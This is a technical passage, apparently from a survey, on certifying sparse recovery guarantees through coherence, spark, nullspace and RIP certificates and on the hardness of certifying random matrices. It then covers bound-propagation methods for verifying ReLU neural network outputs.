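No smaller set is dependent. Suppose p spikes and q patterns, with suitable coefficients, produce the same non-zero signal s. Let b be the vector of the q pattern coefficients. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so ‖b‖ = ‖s‖. Each entry of s is a sum of the coefficients in b multiplied by ±1/16, so its absolute value is at most ‖b‖₁/16, which is at most √q·‖s‖/16. Only p entries of s are non-zero, so ‖s‖ ≤ √(pq)·‖s‖/16. This gives pq ≥ 256, so p + q ≥ 2√(pq) ≥ 32. The spark is therefore exactly 32, and uniqueness holds up to k = 15.

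This argument is a form of the uncertainty principle, because it shows that a signal can't be very sparse in both bases at once. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, gave an elementary proof of such a principle for any two orthonormal bases. The principle implies spark(A) ≥ 2/μ for every such pair. Tropp reports that Gribonval and Nielsen generalised the bound to L bases, where it becomes (1 + 1/(L − 1))/μ.

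The coherence bound is so loose here because step 1 allows each column to overlap by μ with all k − 1 others, while a spike in this matrix overlaps only with patterns. For p spikes and q patterns, the eigenvalues of G differ from 1 by at most √(pq)/16. With 16 columns, that is at most 1/2, and eight spikes with eight suitably chosen patterns reach it. So δ₁₆ is 0.5, while the coherence test only bounds it by 0.94.

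When A consists of two bases, the linear program has a stronger guarantee, k < (√2 − 1/2)/μ in Tropp's version. The bound is 14.6 in the example, so the program recovers every 14-sparse vector. Feuer and Nemirovski (2003), in *On Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, proved that the underlying condition of Elad and Bruckstein is necessary as well as sufficient, so it cannot be relaxed for pairs of bases in general. In the example, the guarantee fails at k = 16 because the vector with 32 non-zero entries has exactly half its mass on the spikes. Neither calculation settles k = 15 for this matrix.

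For general matrices, by contrast, 1 + 1/μ is the best possible lower bound on the spark from μ alone. The m + 1 unit vectors from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners attain it. For m = 2, they are three vectors in the plane at 120° to one another. Every pair has inner product −1/m, so μ = 1/m. All m + 1 vectors add up to zero and any m are independent, so the spark is m + 1, which equals 1 + 1/μ. *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* (2021) proves by construction that the two known coherence bounds for unions of several orthonormal bases are also tight.

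### Cumulative coherence

A single pair of similar columns can ruin the test, because μ records only the worst overlap. Tropp's cumulative coherence μ₁(j) uses more of the data. For each column, take its j largest overlaps with other columns and add them up; μ₁(j) is the largest such sum. It needs the same inner products as μ, plus some sorting. Gershgorin's argument then gives eigenvalues of at least 1 − μ₁(k − 1), and Tropp proves that both the linear program and orthogonal matching pursuit succeed whenever

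μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

Since μ₁(j) ≤ jμ, this condition holds whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, so the new test never certifies less than the old one.

Suppose that one pair of columns overlaps by 1/4 and no other pair by more than 1/16. Then μ = 1/4, and the basic test works only up to k = 2. The cumulative coherence μ₁(j) is at most 1/4 + (j − 1)/16, so the refined test works up to k = 5. Tropp gives an example with a sequence of signals, each of which starts one step later than the last and is then multiplied by β at every step. Signals that start j steps apart overlap by βʲ. For β = 1/5, the basic test still works only up to k = 2, but μ₁(j) stays below 1/2 for every j, so the refined test works for any finite number of terms. This is an easy case, because the signals are linearly independent and so no two different finite combinations of them could coincide anyway.

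Cumulative coherence does not improve the result for the identity–Hadamard matrix. Each column overlaps with 256 others by exactly 1/16, so μ₁(j) = j/16 for all j up to 256, and the condition again holds only up to k = 8. The two-basis argument does better because it uses information about which columns overlap, which μ₁ discards.

### The square-root limit

However well someone chooses the columns, μ cannot be very small once there are many more columns than rows. The Welch bound makes this precise:

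μ² ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

The proof uses the eigenvalues of the full n × n Gram matrix AᵀA. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are non-zero, because A has only m rows. The sum of squares of m numbers that add up to n is smallest when the numbers are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m. Their sum also equals the sum of the squared matrix entries, which is at most n + n(n − 1)μ². Therefore n²/m ≤ n + n(n − 1)μ², and solving for μ² gives the bound.

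If n is at least 2m, the right-hand side exceeds 1/(2m), so μ > 1/√(2m). The coherence test can then certify only

k < (1 + √(2m))/2.

For a 256 × 512 matrix, the exact Welch bound is μ ≥ 1/√511, or about 0.044, so the certified k is at most 11 for any choice of columns. A matrix made of two orthonormal bases cannot reach this bound, because the squared overlaps of a column from one basis with all the columns of the other add up to 1. At least one overlap is therefore 1/√m or more, which is 1/16 here. The identity–Hadamard matrix attains this minimum, so no other pair of orthonormal bases of this size has lower coherence.

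Random matrices have much better properties than this test can certify. A Gaussian matrix has spark m + 1 with probability 1, as Bruckstein and colleagues note, so uniqueness holds up to k = m/2. But its coherence is worse than that of a carefully built matrix, typically of order √(log n / m), because some of the many pairs of columns overlap strongly by chance. In a 256 × 512 Gaussian matrix, the largest of the 130,816 overlaps is usually near 0.28.

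| 256 × 512 matrix | Identity–Hadamard | Gaussian (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual coherence | 0.0625 | about 0.28 |
| Largest k that coherence certifies | 8 | 2 |
| True spark | 32 | 257 |
| Largest k with a unique answer | 15 | 128 |

Ranking these two matrices by certified k would put them in the wrong order, because the Gaussian matrix has unique answers up to a larger k despite its lower certified k. The gap between the certified k and the actual limit also widens with matrix size. For 10,000 rows and 20,000 columns, coherence can certify at most k = 71, whereas a Gaussian matrix has unique answers up to k = 5,000. The linear program also succeeds on Gaussian matrices for k of order m/log(n/k), which is far above √m when m is large.

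### Choosing a matrix that passes

An engineer who is free to choose the matrix can include the certificate in the specification and pick a matrix whose structure keeps every overlap small. The identity–Hadamard matrix is one example, and anyone who receives it can confirm the guarantee for k = 8 by recomputing the inner products. That guarantee is enough for a device that needs only k = 8, even though a Gaussian matrix would probably support a far larger k.

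Redrawing a random matrix until one passes the test is not a practical alternative to constructing a structured one. Certifying even k = 3 for a 256 × 512 matrix requires every overlap to be below 1/5. A typical Gaussian draw has more than 150 pairs above that level, so a draw with none is extremely unlikely.

Designers can choose from several families of low-coherence matrices. Tropp notes that for some values of m one can join m or even m + 1 orthonormal bases, with complex entries, and keep μ at 1/√m. The resulting dictionary has about m² columns and the same certified k as a single well-chosen pair of bases. Equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of columns meets the Welch bound exactly, have the lowest possible coherence but exist only for certain combinations of m and n. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* surveys such constructions and treats coherence and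 RIP as the two conditions that guide them. Structure can tighten the bound but also lower the true quantity. The regular arrangement of signs that keeps every overlap at 1/16 also produces the 32 dependent columns, which a Gaussian matrix would almost surely not have.

Coherence can also be used to prove RIP for explicit matrices, meaning matrices given by a formula. Since δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ and μ is at least of order 1/√m, such a proof only works for k up to order √m. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) calls this limit the "square-root bottleneck" and reports that it led Terence Tao to pose the construction of better explicit matrices as an open problem. Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues were the first to prove RIP for explicit matrices beyond this limit, in *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems* (2010).

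Overlaps have signs, or angles in the complex plane, and partly cancel. Gershgorin's theorem ignores this because it adds up their absolute values, so the proof for the new construction had to account for the cancellation. The columns are chirps, waves whose frequency changes steadily, with entries e^(2πi(ax² + bx)/p)/√p for x = 1, …, p, where p is a prime and the pair (a, b) labels the column. The proof takes any two disjoint sets of up to about √p columns, adds up the columns in each set, and shows that the inner product of the two sums is much smaller than the individual overlaps would allow. The labels (a, b) have to be chosen carefully, and the proof uses additive combinatorics, the study of sums and differences within sets of numbers, to show that cancellation occurs for every choice of the two sets. A further lemma derives RIP from that estimate.

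The gain over √m is minute. *Explicit RIP matrices* (Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan, 2021) gives the order reached as a constant times m raised to the power 1/2 + ε/4. The original construction gave ε of about 2 × 10⁻²², a second version by the same group gave 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, and Ford and colleagues raised it to 3.26 × 10⁻⁷ by using newer combinatorial results in the old argument. Even with that value, and ignoring the constant, the gain reaches a factor of 2 only when m has about 3.7 million digits. The proof also depends on the arithmetic of this one family of columns, so it doesn't provide a test for other matrices.

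## Stronger certificates from convex optimisation, and where efficient ones stop

The coherence test applies one fixed formula to the inner products of the columns. Convex optimisation is more flexible because a solver can search a whole family of valid bounds for the smallest. Two papers from 2008 used this approach to bound the nullspace constant αₖ, the largest share of ‖x‖₁ that any k entries of a nonzero x can hold when Ax = 0. Minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if αₖ < 1/2, so any upper bound below 1/2 is a certificate.

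### A linear program that searches for the certificate

Iouditski and Nemirovski (2008), in *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization*, start from a simple identity. Let Y be any m × n matrix. If Ax = 0, then YᵀAx = 0 as well, so

x = (I − YᵀA)x.

Call the matrix in brackets M. The identity expresses x as a weighted sum of the columns of M, where the weights are the entries of x. Let the top-k sum of a vector be the total of its k largest entries in absolute value. By the triangle inequality, the top-k sum of x is at most the sum, over all columns j, of |xⱼ| times the top-k sum of column j. If ‖x‖₁ = 1, the weights |xⱼ| add up to 1, and therefore

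αₖ ≤ the largest top-k sum of any column of I − YᵀA.

This holds for every Y, though most choices are useless. For example, Y = 0 gives M = I and a bound of 1. The right-hand side is a convex, piecewise linear function of the entries of Y, so a linear program of polynomial size finds the best Y. Anyone can check the resulting bound without trusting the solver by computing I − YᵀA from that Y and adding up the k largest entries in each column.

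The repaired 2 × 3 matrix A from the section on sparse recovery has columns (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). If Y has columns (2/9, −1/9), (−1/9, 2/9) and (1/9, 1/9), every entry of I − YᵀA is 1/3 or −1/3. This gives the bound α₁ ≤ 1/3, which equals the true value of α₁.

The bound is exact here because k = 1, and Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that the optimum always equals α₁ in that case. α₁ can therefore be computed efficiently. For larger k there can be a relaxation gap. The computation also grows, because the solver must choose all mn entries of Y together (131,072 unknowns for a 256 × 512 matrix), whereas for k = 1 the problem splits into n separate programs with m unknowns each. Since k entries can hold at most k times the share of the largest one, kα₁ is also an upper bound on αₖ, looser but easier to compute.

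The columns of Y give each entry of x its own multiplier, which avoids a failure of the textbook method, Lagrangian relaxation. That method adds a single vector v that penalises violations of Ax = 0. The penalised objective is 1 + v·aᵢ at x = eᵢ and 1 − v·aᵢ at x = −eᵢ. One of these is at least 1, so the bound never falls below 1. *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery of sparse signals with sign restrictions* (2009) points out this failure for symmetric problems in general.

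### What the linear program gains over coherence

If the columns of A have length 1, we can choose Y = A/(1 + μ). The diagonal entries of I − YᵀA are then 1 − 1/(1 + μ) = μ/(1 + μ), and the other entries are no larger in absolute value. Every top-k sum is therefore at most kμ/(1 + μ), which is the coherence bound from the previous section.

Other multiples of A give the refined test. For Y = tA, with t between 0 and 1, a column's top-k sum is at most the larger of 1 − t + tμ₁(k − 1) and tμ₁(k), where μ₁ is Tropp's cumulative coherence. These two bounds are equal at t = 1/(1 + μ₁(k) − μ₁(k − 1)), and their common value is below 1/2 exactly when μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1, which is Tropp's condition. The linear program optimises over every Y, so it certifies every k that either coherence test certifies.

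The linear program can certify much more than the coherence test when the measurements use mismatched units. Multiplying A on the left by an invertible matrix T leaves its null space unchanged. The linear program's bound also stays the same, because Y can absorb T, but the coherence can change. Multiplying the first row of the 256 × 512 identity–Hadamard matrix by 100, as if one sensor reported in centimetres and the others in metres, nearly aligns the Hadamard columns with that row's axis and raises the coherence from 0.0625 to 0.987. The coherence test then certifies only k = 1, while the linear program still certifies k = 8.

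On the original identity–Hadamard matrix, however, the linear program certifies at most k = 8, as coherence does. The null space of this matrix has many symmetries, each a reordering of the entries with some sign changes, and averaging any Y over all of them does not worsen the bound. After averaging, every column of M has some number a on the diagonal, 256 entries of size |1 − a|/16, and zeros elsewhere. For k up to 16, the best choice is a = 1/17, which gives a bound of k/17. Yet ℓ1 minimisation recovers every 14-sparse vector from this matrix, by the theorem for pairs of bases.

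Iouditski and Nemirovski describe their experiments as very preliminary, but report that the linear program can significantly outperform coherence, the only other tractable certificate they knew of at the time.

The certificate also bounds the reconstruction error when measurements are noisy. If the certified bound is a, each column of Y has length at most β, and the measurement error has length at most ε, their theorem limits the ℓ1 error in reconstructing a k-sparse vector to 4kβε/(1 − 2a). For the identity–Hadamard matrix, this limit is about 28ε at k = 4 and 512ε at k = 8. The certificate for k = 8 therefore guarantees exact recovery from noiseless measurements, but its error bound is too loose to guarantee much when there is noise.

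Linear programming can also help disprove the claim. The search starts with k positions and a sign for each, and a linear program finds the null vector x with ‖x‖₁ = 1 that has the largest signed sum over those positions. The next round uses the positions and signs of the k entries of x that are largest in absolute value. The signed sum never decreases, so each round gives an equal or better lower bound on αₖ. If the bound reaches 1/2, recovery fails for some k-sparse vector. Several random starting points help, since the search can get stuck.

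### A semidefinite relaxation

d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui (2008), in *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming*, write αₖ as the maximum of y·x over pairs of vectors. Here x satisfies Ax = 0 and ‖x‖₁ ≤ 1, while y has entries between −1 and 1 and ‖y‖₁ ≤ k. The best y simply puts ±1 on the k largest entries of x.

The problem is hard because it multiplies two unknown vectors, x and y. The method replaces the products with new unknowns, using a matrix X in place of xxᵀ, V in place of yyᵀ and Z in place of yxᵀ. The objective y·x becomes the trace of Z, and Ax = 0 becomes AXAᵀ = 0. The limits on x and y become limits on the absolute values of the matrix entries; for example, those of X may add up to at most 1 and those of Z to at most k. When X, V and Z are true products, they form a 2n × 2n matrix that has rank 1 and no negative eigenvalues. Dropping the rank condition leaves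 a semidefinite program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The relaxation for sign vectors in the opening section drops the same condition.

Genuine products satisfy the limit on Z automatically, but without the rank condition the other constraints no longer imply it. Including it significantly tightened the bound on most examples in d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui's experiments.

By weak duality, any feasible solution of the dual problem with a value below 1/2 proves that αₖ < 1/2. To verify the proof, the recipient checks that one matrix has no negative eigenvalues and adds up some entries. The relaxed solution also yields attacks when used as the covariance matrix for drawing random Gaussian pairs (x, y). Because AXAᵀ = 0, every x lies in the null space of A, and after rescaling, each pair gives a lower bound on αₖ. In the worst case, this bound is too low by a factor of order n.

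In numerical experiments, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui found that their bounds were slightly better than those of the linear program but took significantly more computation. With n = 512, the unknown matrix has more than half a million distinct entries.

### Both methods stop near √m

Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that their conditions cannot certify any k above 2√(2m) unless A is nearly square. For n ≥ 2m, a short argument gives a limit of the same form.

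1. Keep any 2m columns of A and the matching columns of Y. This only deletes rows and columns of M, so no top-k sum increases.
2. M leaves every null vector of A unchanged, and the null space now has at least m dimensions. The squares of all the entries of M therefore add up to at least m, and in at least one of the 2m columns they add up to 1/2 or more.
3. Suppose this column has a top-k sum below 1/2. The squares of its k largest entries then add up to less than 1/4. Each remaining entry is smaller than 1/(2k), and there are fewer than 2m of them, so their squares add up to less than m/(2k²).
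4. Hence 1/4 + m/(2k²) > 1/2, which gives k < √(2m).

For 256 rows the limit is k = 22, and for 10,000 rows it is k = 141. These are about twice the most that coherence can certify, but far below what large Gaussian matrices allow. Iouditski and Nemirovski show that if A satisfies RIP of order r with constant 1/4, their program certifies some k of at least order √r.

The semidefinite relaxation also has this asymptotic limit, according to d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui. Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016) show in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification* that the same is true of the other tractable tests proposed by then, which all fail when n ≥ 2m unless m is of order k². Since several quite different methods share this limit, the obstacle may lie in the problem rather than in the methods.

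### Why a sound verifier might have to give up

The argument for this suspicion uses two distributions of matrices. Let Q be the distribution of Gaussian matrices, and let P be a distribution of matrices that resemble them but contain a planted violation, such as a hidden sparse vector that the matrix shrinks far too much. We choose k and the planted violation so that almost every matrix from Q has the desired property and almost every matrix from P lacks it.

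1. Take a verifier that is sound and runs in polynomial time. Soundness covers every input, so on a matrix from P it almost always returns "unknown".
2. Suppose that it certifies a fraction p of the matrices from Q.
3. Anyone can now use it to guess where a matrix came from, by answering "Q" when it certifies and "P" when it does not. The answer is "Q" for a fraction p of the honest matrices and for almost none of the planted ones.
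4. If no polynomial-time test can tell Q from P noticeably better than chance, p must be close to 0. The verifier returns "unknown" on almost every Gaussian matrix, although almost every Gaussian matrix has the property.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the assumption. If one assumes only that no efficient test is right almost every time, it follows only that no sound and efficient verifier certifies almost all Gaussian matrices, though such a verifier might still certify half of them.

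Nobody ever has to hand the verifier a planted matrix for this to apply. The guarantee that it would not certify one is enough.

In *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) plant the violation along a random vector x of length about 1. About k/2 of its entries are non-zero, and these have equal size and random signs. They then draw the rows of A from a Gaussian distribution with reduced variance in the direction of x. Keeping about 21 per cent of the variance breaks RIP with δ = 0.4, because ‖Ax‖² is then near 0.21 and RIP requires at least 0.6.

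This is hard to notice when the shift it causes is small compared with random fluctuations. The planting shifts the expected inner product of two columns in the support of x by roughly 1.6/k, while inner products in a Gaussian matrix fluctuate by about 1/√m. The shift stands out if k is far below √m, but with m = 10,000 and k = 1,000 it is 0.0016, against fluctuations of 0.01. Summing the inner products over the many pairs of columns that carry the shift would reveal it, but that requires knowing which pairs to include.

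### Hidden cliques and dense subgraphs

Koiran and Zouzias (2012), in *Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property*, base their reason to believe that no efficient test exists on the well-studied hidden clique problem. In a random network where each pair of n points is linked with probability 1/2, the largest clique, a set of points that are all linked to one another, typically has about 2·log₂n members. Choosing a larger set of points at random and adding all the missing links between them hides a larger clique in the network. Polynomial-time algorithms can find this clique if it has about √n members, but most researchers believe that no such algorithm can even detect it if it has n^c members with c below 1/2.

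Koiran and Zouzias assume a consequence of this, which is that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify, for most random graphs, that the graph has no clique of size n^(1/2 − ε). They then turn the graph into a matrix.

1. Let S have +1 for each linked pair, −1 for each unlinked pair and 0 on the diagonal, and let B = I + 0.3·S/√n.
2. For nearly every random network B has no negative eigenvalues, so it equals CᵀC for some square matrix C. The columns of C have length 1, and their inner products are all ±0.3/√n.
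3. If the network is random, C satisfies RIP with a small constant with high probability.
4. If the network contains a clique of size k, spread a unit vector x evenly over its members. Then ‖Cx‖² = 1 + 0.3(k − 1)/√n, so RIP of order k fails for every constant below 0.3(k − 1)/√n.

Efficiently approximating RIP constants would therefore certify the absence of cliques. Under their hypothesis, for k = n^(1/3), no polynomial-time algorithm can tell matrices with δₖ at most n^(−1/4) from matrices with δₖ at least n^(−1/6)/4. The ratio of the second bound to the first grows with n, which rules out polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor. They obtain similar results for k = n^a, with any a between 0 and 1, and for matrices with more columns than rows.

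Both constants tend to zero in these results, although recovery only requires a constant as small as 0.4 or 0.7. Koiran and Zouzias acknowledge that a polynomial-time algorithm could still separate matrices with small constants from those with constants above, say, 0.1, and could then certify most random matrices. The result is also very asymptotic, since in the example for k = n^(1/3) the second threshold overtakes the first only when n exceeds about 17 million. An earlier manuscript, *On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Koiran and Zouzias, 2011), had ruled out distinguishing two fixed constants, but it relied on a nonstandard hypothesis, which amounts to the claim that a simple eigenvalue test for unusually dense groups of points is optimal up to a constant factor.

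Wang and colleagues study how to certify that random matrices have RIP. They define a certifier as a procedure that never accepts a matrix without RIP and accepts at least two thirds of random matrices, and they note that any other fixed fraction would work. Random matrices have RIP when m is well above k·log n/δ², and a coherence check is a certifier once m exceeds a constant times k²·log n/δ². Their theorem rules out, for any α below 1, a polynomial-time certifier that works whenever m is well above k^(1+α)·log n/δ².

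Wang and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can detect a planted group of points with unusually many links among them. This assumption is weaker than the one about cliques, and it would still hold if someone found an algorithm that exploits some special feature of cliques. The theorem covers entries that are Gaussian or have similarly light tails. In the hard cases that the proof constructs, though, δ again tends to zero, and the case of constant δ remains open.

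### Running time against certified sparsity

Giving up polynomial time buys a higher certified k, and Koiran and Zouzias have an algorithm that does this gradually. It uses an inequality for matrices with columns of length 1:

δₖ ≤ δᵣ·(k − 1)/(r − 1) for 2 ≤ r ≤ k.

The proof works by counting how often each term appears in a sum. For a k-sparse x, the difference ‖Ax‖² − ‖x‖² is a sum over pairs of its non-zero entries. If we take the same sum for every set of r of these entries and add the results, each pair appears C(k−2, r−2) times and each xᵢ² appears C(k−1, r−1) times, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The second count divided by the first is (k − 1)/(r − 1). At r = 2 the inequality is the coherence bound, because δ₂ = μ.

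Their "lazy" algorithm computes δᵣ by brute force for a manageable r and extrapolates to an upper bound on δₖ. On the identity–Hadamard matrix, r = 4 requires checking about 2.8 billion sets of columns, which is feasible, and gives δ₄ = 1/8. It follows that δ₁₆ ≤ 5/8, whereas coherence gives a bound of 15/16 and the true value is 1/2. With the recovery threshold of 0.707 for δ₂ₖ, the largest sparsity certifiable through RIP rises from 6 using coherence to 8 using the lazy algorithm.

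For random matrices, checking all sets of √m columns certifies k up to about m^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. Checking all sets of r = (log n)^3 columns takes slightly more than polynomial time and certifies k beyond √m by a factor of order log n.

To reach a given k on a random matrix, the algorithm needs r of about k²/m, and so roughly n^(k²/m) steps. Ding and colleagues argue that this is essentially optimal for Gaussian matrices. They consider tests that evaluate a polynomial in the matrix's entries, where a polynomial succeeds if its average is 0 over unplanted matrices and 1 over planted ones, with a variance that tends to zero in both cases. They prove that no polynomial of degree far below k²/m succeeds.

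Ding and colleagues rely on the low-degree conjecture to extend this from polynomials to all algorithms. The conjecture is that, for natural problems of this kind, polynomials of degree D do as well as any algorithm that takes about n^D steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Its predictions agree with the best known algorithms for planted cliques, community detection and several related problems. It has to exclude problems with exact algebraic structure, such as large systems of equations over bits that Gaussian elimination solves quickly but on which low-degree polynomials fail. Ding and colleagues admit that a formal version in the literature does not quite apply to their two distributions, though they expect the conjecture to hold for them. The theorem about polynomials does not depend on the conjecture, and it covers a large class of methods.

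For 10,000 rows and 20,000 columns, the formula gives the following.

| Sparsity k | k²/m | n^(k²/m) steps | Sets of k columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20,000 | about 10²⁷² |
| 200 | 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | about 10⁴⁸⁵ |
| 500 | 25 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰⁷ | about 10¹⁰¹⁴ |

At a trillion steps per second, k = 200 would take about two days and k = 500 about 10⁸⁸ years. These figures are too rough for planning a computation because the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the exponent for k = 200 were 40 instead of 4, that case would be out of reach too. The growth is more reliable than the figures, and doubling k quadruples the exponent.

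### Theorems and conjectures

| Result | Matrices | RIP constant δ | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(2m) limit of the linear program | all with n ≥ 2m | not involved | none, but it covers one method only |
| Weed | worst case | any fixed value | P ≠ NP |
| Koiran and Zouzias | built from random networks | tends to 0 | hidden cliques |
| Wang and colleagues | random, light-tailed entries | tends to 0 | planted dense subgraphs |
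| Ding and colleagues | Gaussian | any fixed value | low-degree conjecture |

Weed's theorem on approximate certification covers the constants that matter for recovery and needs the most widely accepted assumption. It holds even for matrices known to satisfy the upper RIP inequality. But the proof uses matrices that encode logic puzzles in which exactly one variable in each group of three must be true. These matrices are very different from Gaussian ones, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient certifier for almost every Gaussian matrix.

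No one has proved that such a certifier cannot exist. According to Ding and colleagues, current techniques cannot prove this kind of average-case hardness even assuming P ≠ NP. If the conjectures were wrong, engineers could draw Gaussian matrices until one passed, and so obtain certified matrices far better than any explicit construction provides.

The average-case results also concern RIP, while exact recovery needs only αₖ < 1/2. In the planted matrices of Ding and colleagues, A shortens the hidden vector but does not send it to zero, which violates RIP but does not necessarily prevent exact recovery. Applying the distinguishing argument to the nullspace property would require planting a null vector with at least half of its mass on k entries and arguing that this is also hard to detect.

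The distinguishing argument limits only what a verifier can find for itself in the time allowed. Short proofs that are hard to find may still exist. A supplier with far more computing time, or with knowledge of how the matrix was made, might be able to attach one, and it could be quick to check. But once k reaches √(2m) and n is at least 2m, no suitable certificate of the form Y exists.

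## Certified bounds on the outputs of a neural network

For a neural network, the hard quantity is usually the largest value that some score takes over a region of inputs. Let f be the network, X the region, c a vector of weights and t a threshold. The verification problem is to prove that

c·f(x) ≤ t for every x in X.

Much of the research concerns robustness. An image classifier with ten classes computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. To prove that the classifier labels every image in X as a cat, a verifier shows for every other class that that class's score minus the cat score stays below zero. X is typically a box around one photograph, in which every pixel value may change by at most ε. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 allows a change of one level.

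### Finding a violation is NP-complete

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a property violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. In *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) cite this result as the reason complete verifiers can need an exponential number of steps.

The idea behind such proofs also appears in test problems from the field's yearly competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each problem is a logic puzzle rewritten as a network. A puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. In a slightly simplified version, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and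 the output is the sum of two kinds of terms.

1. The clause above becomes the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). On inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
2. Each variable x contributes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

The output is never negative, and it reaches 0 only at an assignment that satisfies every clause. The output is therefore positive on the whole cube exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast and complete verifier would solve all such puzzles, even though these networks have just one hidden layer.

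The difficulty comes from unstable units, which are on for some inputs in X and off for others. The rest are called stable. N unstable units allow up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns, though usually far fewer occur. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have 300 ReLU units and five inputs. If all 300 units were in a single layer, each would cut the five-dimensional input space along one flat boundary, and 300 cuts make at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ pieces. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns, but still a lot to check one by one. The real networks have six layers, and the boundaries of units in later layers can bend, which can create more pieces.

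### Intervals and triangles

Interval propagation is the sound method that needs the least computation. It stores a lower and an upper limit for every unit. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU that receives values in [l, u] outputs values in [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

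The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a largest output of 1 on [−1, 1]. The interval bound is 2 because it adds the maximum of each unit, which is 1, even though the units reach their maxima at opposite ends of the input range. Splitting the range at 0 makes the bound exact. The second unit is always 0 on [0, 1] and the first is always 0 on [−1, 0], so the interval bound is 1 on both halves.

The triangle relaxation keeps track of how a unit's output y depends on its incoming value z. If z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU is the triangle

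y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These conditions are linear, so together with the network's equations they form a linear program. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), they give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The right-hand sides sum to 1 for every x, so the bound is exact without splitting.

The triangle relaxation is not exact for the maximum of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), on the unit square. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], so the relaxation gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The output is then at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), where the true output is 1. Interval arithmetic gives a looser upper bound of 2.

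Cutting the square into smaller squares of side s narrows the relaxation gap. The worst interval bound is then 1 + s, and the worst triangle bound is 1 + s/2. To prove that the maximum is at most 1.1, intervals need 100 squares and triangles need 25. Neither method can prove the sharp bound of 1 with any finite grid, because the gap never closes completely.

### Linear bound propagation

A general-purpose solver is slow on the linear program for a large network. The CROWN family of verifiers instead uses linear bound propagation, which computes bounds through matrix multiplications that run well on graphics processors.

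1. Find a range [l, u] for the incoming value of every unit, using earlier passes of the same method.
2. Write the score c·f(x) as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. Replace every unstable ReLU with a straight line. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper side of the triangle. If its coefficient is negative, use a line αz that lies below the ReLU, for some slope α between 0 and 1.
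4. Substitute the weights of the layer before, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
5. The result is a linear function that is never below the score. Its maximum over a box comes from setting each input to one end of its range.

The choice of α can greatly affect how tight the bound is. The function x − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] has a maximum of 0. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives the upper bound (1 − α)x, which is at most 1 − α. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 1, while α = 1 gives the exact maximum, 0. The variant α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, as every feasible solution of a dual problem does, so the search can stop at any time.

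### Barriers for convex relaxations

Choosing different lines cannot tighten the triangle bound for the maximum, because the triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) studies the best relaxation that treats each nonlinear unit separately. For networks with several hidden layers, that relaxation allows a strictly larger set than the tightest convex relaxation of the whole network, even given the exact range of every unit.

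Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum on the unit square, so rewriting such a network does not make the bounds exact either. If a small error is acceptable, the usual continuous functions can be approximated by networks that even interval bounds can verify, but the known construction is likely to be exponentially large, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

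Multi-neuron relaxations describe several values jointly. In the example, x₁ ≤ 1 implies ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ everywhere on the square. Adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The triangle relaxation does not include this condition because it relates the unit's output only to the difference x₁ − x₂, not to x₂ itself.

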